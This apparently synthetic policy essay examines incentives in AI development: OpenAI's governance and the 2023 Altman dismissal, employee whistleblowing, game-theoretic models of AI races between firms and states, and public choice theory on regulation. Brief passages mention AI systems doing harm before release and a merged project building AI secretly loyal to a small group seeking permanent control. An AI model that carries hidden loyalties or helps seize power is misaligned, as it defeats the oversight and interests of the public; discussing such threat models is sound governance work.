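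The rule's effect depends on the people who apply it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation also owns 26 per cent of the business, so it stands to gain about $1.3 billion from a release worth $5 billion. It could sell that stake without losing control, because a separate class of shares carries the power to appoint directors (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). A sale would remove the conflict of interest, at least for the Foundation.

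Stokel-Walker reports that normally an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in only if it learns of a problem in time. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati did not believe Altman was telling the truth.

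Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because nobody has evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board did once use its greatest power, which is to decide who runs the company.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and then to the rest of the staff.

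By the following Monday night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they could not work for "people that lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

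The employees had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, and understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track, at up to $1 billion or possibly more. If employees alone had sold $1 billion of shares, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

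Money was probably not the only reason. The board never clearly explained its decision to the staff, many of whom trusted Altman, and they may have sincerely believed that the mission would suffer. But many did not want to work at Microsoft and saw the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on Business Insider's reporting.

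An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, although accounts still differ. It would therefore be wrong to say that employees overruled a safety decision, but they did oppose the board, whatever its reasons were. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff, who had somewhere else to work. A future board that blocked a valuable release could face the same threat.

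The crisis also weakened the legal structure. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, and the first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

### Resignations and warnings

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic.

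These resignations put pressure on firms to be more cautious, but it is hard to tell how much. A firm that can't replace its safety researchers has a reason to keep them happy, and customers and regulators learn something from a public resignation that they might not otherwise. But the employees who leave are the ones most likely to have objected to the next release. If they move to a more careful company, their old employer loses those likely objectors to a company that needs them less.

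Under OpenAI's exit agreements, some departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they would not promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. OpenAI abandoned the terms in May 2024 after press reports.

The next month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over safety, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

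In 2023, 747 people signed the letter to bring back Altman, while 13 signed the 2024 letter about risk. The letters aren't strictly comparable, since the first responded to an internal emergency that involved everyone at the company and the second was a general appeal. Still, the financial incentives were opposite. Signing the first letter helped employees sell their shares, while speaking out in 2024 could put those shares at risk.

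In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing the part of its restructuring plan that would end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part the following month. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to prompting by the attorneys general, so the former employees may have had little to do with it. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

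California then met part of the demand for a right to warn. A law that took effect in January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. It doesn't protect an engineer who notices a problem but does no such work. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law makes speaking up less risky, but it doesn't give employees with valuable shares a reason to want to stop a release.

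Staff have also pressed for restraint on matters other than catastrophic accidents. In 2026, OpenAI employees publicly sided with Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

### When concern becomes a reason to race

Everything so far assumes that a firm becomes more cautious as it takes more account of outside harm. The opposite can happen if the firm thinks that its rivals are more dangerous, which is the idea behind Tan's saviour premium. Let π_self be the chance that the firm's own AI is safe, as the firm sees it, and π_rival the chance that its rival's is. If the winner takes the whole prize V, the advantage of leading over following is

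L − F = π_self·V − I + D·(π_self − π_rival)

where I is again the cost of deployment and D each player's loss from a catastrophe. The last term is the premium, meaning what the firm believes it gains, apart from the prize, by keeping deployment out of less careful hands. The table shows how large the prize must be for a firm to prefer leading, when I is 1 and the firm puts its own chance of safety at 0.8.

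| Firm's estimate of its rival's chance of safety | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | Below 0 |

The first row is the earlier case, where the size of the catastrophe cancels out. If a firm trusts itself even slightly more than it trusts its rival, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy. The firms most worried about disaster could therefore race the hardest.

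The premium also changes the trillion-dollar example. Suppose the firm counts society's losses in full and thinks a rival is about to release a similar model with a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster, twice its own. If the firm's release is certain to keep the rival's model off the market, it cuts society's expected loss from $200 billion to $100 billion. If the rival releases anyway, the firm's release adds $100 billion to the expected loss. Allowing for the $5 billion it earns, the firm should release only if it has more than a 47.5 per cent chance of keeping the rival's model off the market.

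That condition is hard to meet at present, because one company's release usually adds to the others. Tan's formula describes a single decisive system whose deployment ends the race, so the saviour premium is a better argument for deploying that system first than for selling the next chatbot.

The belief behind the premium is also suspiciously convenient, because it justifies what would be profitable anyway. Tan finds versions of it in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, although Altman's version is mainly about keeping advanced AI out of authoritarian hands. They can't all run the safest company. A firm that sincerely cares about outside harm can also underestimate the risk. In the example, a firm that counted every dollar of that harm would still release the model if it estimated the chance of disaster at below 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of the true figure.

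### Have rivals copied the careful firms?

Safety-minded firms reply that a company at the frontier, even if it doesn't win, can study the most capable models, speak to governments with authority, and set standards that others come under pressure to match. Tan cites Amodei's case that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Anthropic calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". If it works, a careful firm takes into account a larger share of the harm it could cause and leads its rivals to do the same.

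The best evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and other companies later. This is the order we would expect if rivals were copying Anthropic. However, the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks. Some of them might therefore have published frameworks even if Anthropic had never existed.

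A framework also costs little to publish, but the $2 billion tests in the example would not pay for themselves, so a rival would need another reason to copy them, such as pressure from customers or a legal requirement. Companies have since weakened some of their frameworks, which suggests that they may not keep to a standard even after it spreads.

Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice for a firm than admitting outside evaluators. On Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, even Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. That is understandable, since a company that slows down alone may lose its influence along with its lead, but it also leaves rivals with no example of unilateral slowing to copy.

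A careful firm that enters the market may improve standards, but it also adds a strong competitor, which in Gan's model makes the others race harder even if the newcomer has good intentions. To outweigh that effect, the firm would have to get its rivals to adopt precautions that add substantial expense or delay. The spread of published frameworks is not evidence that any firm has done this.

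## Why would politicians and agencies mismanage the same risk?

A government that had to approve the $5 billion release from the earlier example would have no profit at stake, so it could count the expected $100 billion of harm in full. But a minister or agency head would make the decision, and that person wouldn't bear the $100 billion either. They could lose an election, a budget or a career. Public choice theorists have described several ways such stakes distort decisions. Some lead officials to neglect a catastrophic risk, while others lead them to over-regulate everyday uses of AI.

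### Voters with little reason to learn

Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why a sensible voter may choose to stay uninformed. Studying a policy takes time, and it benefits the voter only if their vote decides the election. Suppose the chance of that is one in 10 million, and the better candidate would cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*). At that value, the cut is worth $10,000 to each person, but the chance of bringing it about by voting is worth a tenth of a cent.

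The result changes if voters care about other people. To someone who counts the benefit to all 330 million Americans, the same vote is worth $330,000. But that voter still has to work out which candidate would reduce the risk, which is hard for someone who knows little about AI. In March 2026, 53 per cent of US adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, much the same as a year earlier.

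### Small groups that organise

Mancur Olson applied the free-rider problem to politics in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and save the public $33 billion, or $100 a person. Each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule. Hardly anyone will campaign to gain $100, especially since they would get it anyway if others did the work. So the rule may fail, although its benefits are more than three times its costs.

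Groups other than AI companies are organised too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies among those whose income AI threatens. A central AI regulator would give them all a single office to lobby. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Such a rule would make legal advice more expensive without making it harder to design a pathogen. Olson's theory is therefore consistent with a lot of AI regulation, but much of it would protect jobs and royalties.

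### Agencies that want bigger budgets

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen assumed that officials want larger budgets, which bring them staff, pay and prestige. The legislature knows what it wants from an agency, but only the agency knows what the work costs, so the agency can offer the legislature a large programme or nothing.

Suppose inspecting an AI model costs $2 million. The first inspection is worth $10 million to the public, and each further one is worth $100,000 less than the one before. The best number is about 80, where an extra inspection is worth what it costs, and the public's net gain is $320 million. Niskanen's agency expands until the programme's total benefits barely cover its total costs. It carries out about 160 inspections, twice the best number, at a cost of $320 million, and the public has no net gain.

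Ball describes the opposite problem at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress support this work, yet Congress has not given the agency enough money, its computer systems are outdated, and in March 2025 it faced a possible budget cut. Niskanen's model fails here because the legislature can refuse to pay. For catastrophic risk, underfunding may be the worse failure, because an agency that inspects too little can miss a dangerous model, which could do more harm than wasting money on unnecessary inspections.

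### Visible harm and invisible loss

People blame officials for visible harm, but rarely for benefits that never arrive. Drug approval is the standard example. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the deaths make headlines, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Sam Peltzman concluded in a 1973 study that the stricter drug rules the United States passed in 1962 had hurt patients far more by reducing the supply of new medicines than they had helped by keeping out useless ones.

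An AI regulator would face the same imbalance over, say, a medical chatbot. One fatal piece of advice could end an official's career, while thousands of people who never got advice would not complain. The imbalance reverses once a product is popular, because its users will notice if an official takes it away. An official worried about blame may therefore be too strict with new products and too lenient with established ones, whatever their risk of catastrophe.

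### Favours worth fighting for

In 1967 Gordon Tullock argued that economists had underestimated the cost of tariffs and monopolies because they left out what people spend to win such favours or to stop others from winning them. He compared this to theft, which costs society more than the thief's effort because owners also spend money on locks. Anne Krueger named this spending rent-seeking in 1974, and estimated that the income at stake in Turkey's import licences in 1968 was about 15 per cent of national output.

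Tullock later modelled the contest. Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a licence worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lobbying. Each firm will then spend

V(n − 1) / n²

If a licence to build frontier AI is worth $10 billion and five firms compete for it, each firm spends $1.6 billion trying to win it. That is a total of $8 billion, four times the cost of the safety tests in the earlier example. The money isn't wasted if the government awards the licence to the safest firm, because firms would then compete by making their systems safer. But that only works if officials can tell which firm is safest, and the firms have most of the information.

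### Regulation that suits the regulated

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. In return, an industry can offer politicians votes and money. Peltzman added other groups to the theory in 1976. A politician who wants the most support will also give something to consumers, so the industry seldom gets everything it asks for.

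A rule that costs every AI developer $50 million a year would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in revenue but would bankrupt most start-ups, so the large company might welcome it. Ball points out that regulatory capture needn't involve corruption, since regulators of a complex technology find it hard not to defer to the firms that understand it. But Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

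Stigler and Peltzman were mainly concerned with prices and competition, so their theory doesn't settle whether capture would make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model of the AI race, companies race less hard when they have fewer competitors, so an agency that kept out newcomers might reduce the danger, though customers would pay more. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, but warns that they could become too powerful. If the companies used their influence to avoid safety tests instead, a captured agency would only appear to supervise them.

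### What voters reward after a disaster

Natural disasters are a good test of whether voters reward prevention, because researchers can estimate how much damage it avoids. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes for the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted spending in the three years before each election. They controlled for permanent differences between counties and for national swings, in effect comparing how the same county voted when it had received more or less money.

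Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only money paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, had this effect. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no measurable effect on the vote.

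Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that 1 per cent more spending reduced later damage by about 0.105 per cent. In the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, damage averaged $47 billion, so the saving came to $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7 within one election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. These are average returns, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. But there was room to spend more, since between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

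These voters didn't reward prevention, even when preparedness projects began and ended within one presidential term. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so the voters were not especially short-sighted about time, despite the paper's title. If voters treat AI in the same way, longer terms of office would not give politicians much more reason to prevent a catastrophe.

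Dramatic events can change this for a while. Governments spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 2001, and Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control the year after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put flood defences among the city's top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named them as the top concern. A serious AI accident might therefore create support for precautions that lasts only a year or two.

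Preparedness may also win votes if people can see it. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did 1.9 per cent better in the counties of those communities than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

### Tabarrok and his critics

Maxwell Tabarrok's blog post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) uses public choice theory to argue against giving governments more control over AI. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so Tabarrok expects governments to ignore it, as they have largely ignored the long-term harm from debt and climate change. He also expects them to keep developing military AI while restricting civilian uses to please organised groups.

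Tabarrok adds that even successful campaigns for safety can backfire. For example, the American environmental laws of the 1970s now obstruct clean energy because they require long reviews of solar and wind farms but exempt some oil and gas projects. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's view that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

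Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong. They want to try it because they think doing nothing is more dangerous, much as a surgeon may operate on a patient who would otherwise die. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted that kind of argument because people who expect disaster may be mistaken, and if they are, a drastic remedy could do great harm. He thought strong regulation might lead to totalitarian rule, or put AI in the hands of governments that were worse than companies at making it safe. Wei Dai, another participant, also feared totalitarianism but thought a pause would give people time to work out how to avoid it.

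Much of this disagreement depends on how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent has much more to lose from clumsy regulation than someone who puts it at 80 per cent. Matthew Barnett proposed a test for a one-year pause. About 0.7 per cent of people die each year, and advanced AI might save them, so the pause has to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. The test favours speed, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Kokotajlo accepted the figure and thought that a well-timed pause would cut the risk by ten points or more, but Barnett doubted that anyone had explained how.

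Kokotajlo agreed with Tabarrok that capture was a serious danger, and worried about a "selective pause" that spared the largest companies. As one remedy, Kokotajlo proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. This would also help with Downs's problem, since journalists and campaigners could use the reports to inform voters more easily.

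Another participant, writing as cousin_it, asked why anyone should prefer companies when they care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners look further ahead than politicians do. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician can't sell an office when leaving it. This argument holds for harm to the owner's own property. In the trillion-dollar example, the company's share price should already reflect the 0.1 per cent chance that a disaster destroys the company, an expected loss of $1 billion. But the other $99 billion of expected harm falls on people who don't own shares, so even a company that plans for the next century has no financial reason to count it.

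### Can national selfishness explain the neglect?

Tabarrok's point about borders looks doubtful when the benefit to Americans alone is calculated. At $10 million a life, 330 million American lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so cutting the risk of losing them by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.3 trillion, or more than a tenth of what the country produces in a year. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a government that counted only their lives would leave out most of the lives at stake and still have reason to spend a great deal.

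Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, reach a similar conclusion from more cautious assumptions. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most about $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion, so they give each American a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. They also discount the benefits, which they assume arrive only after ten years.

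| | Simple calculation | Shulman and Thornley, cautious | Shulman and Thornley, less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Americans killed in a catastrophe | All | 5 in 9 | 5 in 9 |
| Cut in the risk | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Yearly discount rate | None | 7% | 3% |
| Value to the United States | $3.3 trillion | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

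Even the cautious figure is well above the cost. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, would benefit Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations either. The weakest assumption is the size of the cut in risk, a judgement that nobody can check against past data. But on the cautious assumptions, the package would pay for itself if it cut the risk by little more than 0.06 points.

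Jones uses a different model, which covers only AI, and finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national output each year to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most scenarios. The main exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Small countries have more reason than large ones to wait for others to act. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $50 billion to New Zealand, which has some 5 million people, but New Zealand could hardly do that alone. The United States can't justify waiting in the same way, so national selfishness can't by itself explain American neglect.

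Short horizons explain more, partly because voters wouldn't notice the benefit even if it arrived soon. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, 40 per cent of the benefit in the simple calculation, or $1.3 trillion, would arrive within one four-year presidential term. But cutting the risk by 0.04 percentage points over a term would prevent a catastrophe in only four terms out of 10,000. In the other 9,996, voters would see only the cost, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that they wouldn't reward the president for paying it. A president who expected the danger to come later would have even less reason to act.

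Public inattention also leads governments to mismanage the risk. Shulman and Thornley note that many people find it hard to grasp how likely or how bad a global catastrophe could be, and that few gain personally from campaigning against one. They think committed campaigners can overcome this, as environmentalists did over several decades.

### Do these theories underrate democracy?

Self-interest is a poor explanation of why people vote at all. More than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, although by Downs's arithmetic each had almost no selfish reason to. People who vote out of duty may also do their jobs out of duty. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able experts who put up with the drawbacks of government work to serve the public. One reader of Tabarrok's post made a similar point about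 the American institute, which had just recruited Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Professional norms like these can improve the advice politicians receive, but they are less likely to change what wins elections.

Donald Wittman offered a broader defence in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), arguing that competition disciplines politicians much as it disciplines firms. Voters don't need to study every policy, because they can follow endorsements from groups they trust, and rival candidates have good reason to expose each other's mistakes. Parties outlast their leaders and have reputations to protect, so they have more reason than any one politician to consider the long term. If a policy wastes billions, a rival can win votes by promising to fix it.

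Disaster spending is hard to reconcile with Wittman's argument. Each dollar spent on preparedness returned about $15, yet over five elections presidents gained no measurable support by providing it. Uninformed voters' mistakes can cancel out if some overvalue prevention and others undervalue it, but here voters as a whole gave it no weight. Project Impact does offer some evidence that politicians can win credit for prevention if they make it visible.

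Polls from 2026 show that voters care about AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll that put the figures at 64 and 8 per cent. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. A politician who puts the race with China ahead of safety is therefore not following most voters' stated priorities.

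But people can express concern in a poll without giving anything up, and the voters Healy and Malhotra studied presumably disliked floods too. Some of the concern is also about everyday costs. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 per cent named higher electricity bills as their greatest worry about AI, while 21 per cent named job losses.

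Voters who want more caution also have no obvious party to support. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better than the other. If Wittman is right, one party should soon try to take up the issue, since nearly two-thirds of adults already think AI is moving too fast.

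## Do governments slow the race or join it?

A government can stop its own companies from racing each other by merging them, licensing only one or imposing a common pace. In Gan's model, ending such a race can make a catastrophe much less likely. But if another country is building the same technology, the government may start racing that country instead, for much the same reasons the companies raced.

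A national government that cares only about its own citizens also creates an externality, because it ignores harm to foreigners. In the trillion-dollar example, the firm bore 1 per cent of an expected $100 billion in harm. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if losses fell in proportion to output, Americans would bear about $25 billion. A US government that cared only about Americans would reject the release unless they gained more than $25 billion from it. That test is much stricter than the firm's, but it leaves out about $75 billion of expected harm to foreigners. A government that fears a rival may not apply even this test, because it will compare releasing the model with letting the rival get ahead.

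### The security dilemma

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to make itself safer often threatens others without meaning to, and they arm in response. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Advanced AI is also hard to classify this way, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's.

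*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives an example of how an arms race can arise. Building nuclear weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. It therefore gains 1, while its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1 and the result is a standoff. If neither builds, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by building, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither built.

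### Where waiting is safe

The Cold War superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons but never fired them at each other. Tan explains why fear of catastrophe could prevent a nuclear first strike but not the deployment of a dangerous AI. For a nuclear strike, V is the prize, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. A state that doesn't attack survives, so waiting is worth 0, and attacking is better only when

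V > [I + (1 − π)·D] / π

In Tan's AI race, waiting gives no such safety, so D cancels out. If the winner takes the whole prize, the threshold is only I/π. The table shows how large the prize must be in each case when I is 1.

| Chance of success (π) | Nuclear strike, D = 20 | Nuclear strike, D = 40 | AI deployment, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 370 | 10 |

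Doubling the damage nearly doubles the prize needed to justify a nuclear strike, but does not affect AI deployment. A state can also deter a strike by hiding its missiles in submarines, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on this history to propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state has less reason to rush if it expects to survive coming second.

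Tan's comparison depends on whether waiting is safe, not on whether the weapon is nuclear. If each side in a crisis were sure the other was about to strike, waiting would offer little protection from nuclear war either. During the Cold War, fear of catastrophe also restrained the use of nuclear weapons much more than their production. The distinction between use and production may not help much with AI, because a system can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did.

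### When restraint can last

In a report published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon are more hopeful than Tan. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI carefully or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm from misaligned AI and other disasters.

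A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Restraint is stable when the cost of doing so exceeds the gain:

c > (0.5 − x)·(A − B)

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. A country's expected payoffs are:

| What the country and its rival do | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
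| It accelerates, the rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful, the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, each does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and a country will hold back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same.

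The same payoffs show how much trust restraint requires. Let q be the chance that the rival is careful. Accelerating gains the country 24 whatever the rival does, but restraint avoids the loss c only if the rival is careful too. So restraint is better when q·c is greater than 24. If c is 40, the country needs to put q above 60 per cent. If c is 80, it only needs to put q above 30 per cent, so restraint requires less trust when the catastrophe would be worse.

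Tan reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming, in effect, that q is zero. Tan describes the difference this way: Abraham and colleagues model a choice that countries make before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and expect the rival to go ahead regardless. If q is zero, no value of c can make restraint worthwhile. Both models also assume that a country can't reduce the danger by holding back alone. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country would have some reason to be careful even if its rival raced.

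Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree about the risk. If instead one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried one, if it expects this, will accelerate too, since 20 is better than −4. Belief in a large prize for being first has a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on policy exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

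### How the end of the race differs from the beginning

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, the other notices and both accelerate from then on. Suppose profits before AGI arrives are the same at either pace. A country that cheats then gains only one round's head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, cheating gains 2.4 instead of 24, so even a cost of 10 is enough to prevent it. At 80 per cent, cheating gains 19.2, and a cost of 10 is too small.

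Restraint is therefore easier to sustain years before AGI than just before it. Tan also expects trouble near the end of the race, when a country that sees its rival about to reach AGI may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Monitoring also has to be quick. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each round, a country that hid its acceleration for six rounds would have about a 47 per cent chance of keeping its head start until the end. That chance would be worth about 11, slightly more than the loss of 10.

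### Merging the Western projects

A government could end the race at home by merging its companies' AGI projects. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project but stress that they could easily be wrong.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. A merger would also remove some useful competition, since rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

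Merging Western AI projects could either lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, giving the West time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task), when Hadshar and Davidson consider safety work especially valuable. But China might merge its own projects in response. If the United States is 12 months ahead and merging saves it six months, its lead grows to 18 months. If China also merges and saves eight months, the American lead falls to 10 months.

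China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and a loss of independent ideas could slow the project too. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might find it politically hard to stop and wait.

The effect on theft is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies would probably try harder and start sooner. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings they could get in through. Merging might keep the models from criminals and small states but not from China, which has the skill and motive to steal them.

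Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing and no competitive reason to sell its best systems widely. It would probably also work more closely with the government than separate companies do. They fear that a small group could use the project to seize permanent control, perhaps by building AI systems secretly loyal to that group. Safeguards could reduce this danger, but a project with that much power might ignore them.

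Their verdict rests partly on their estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentration of power in return for less racing. They would also reconsider if regulation couldn't restrain separate companies, if only a merged project could keep its models secure, or if China lacked the computing power to respond. They think good design matters more than the number of projects.

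### Can a state win a race to superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept race supporters' beliefs that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that the same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous.

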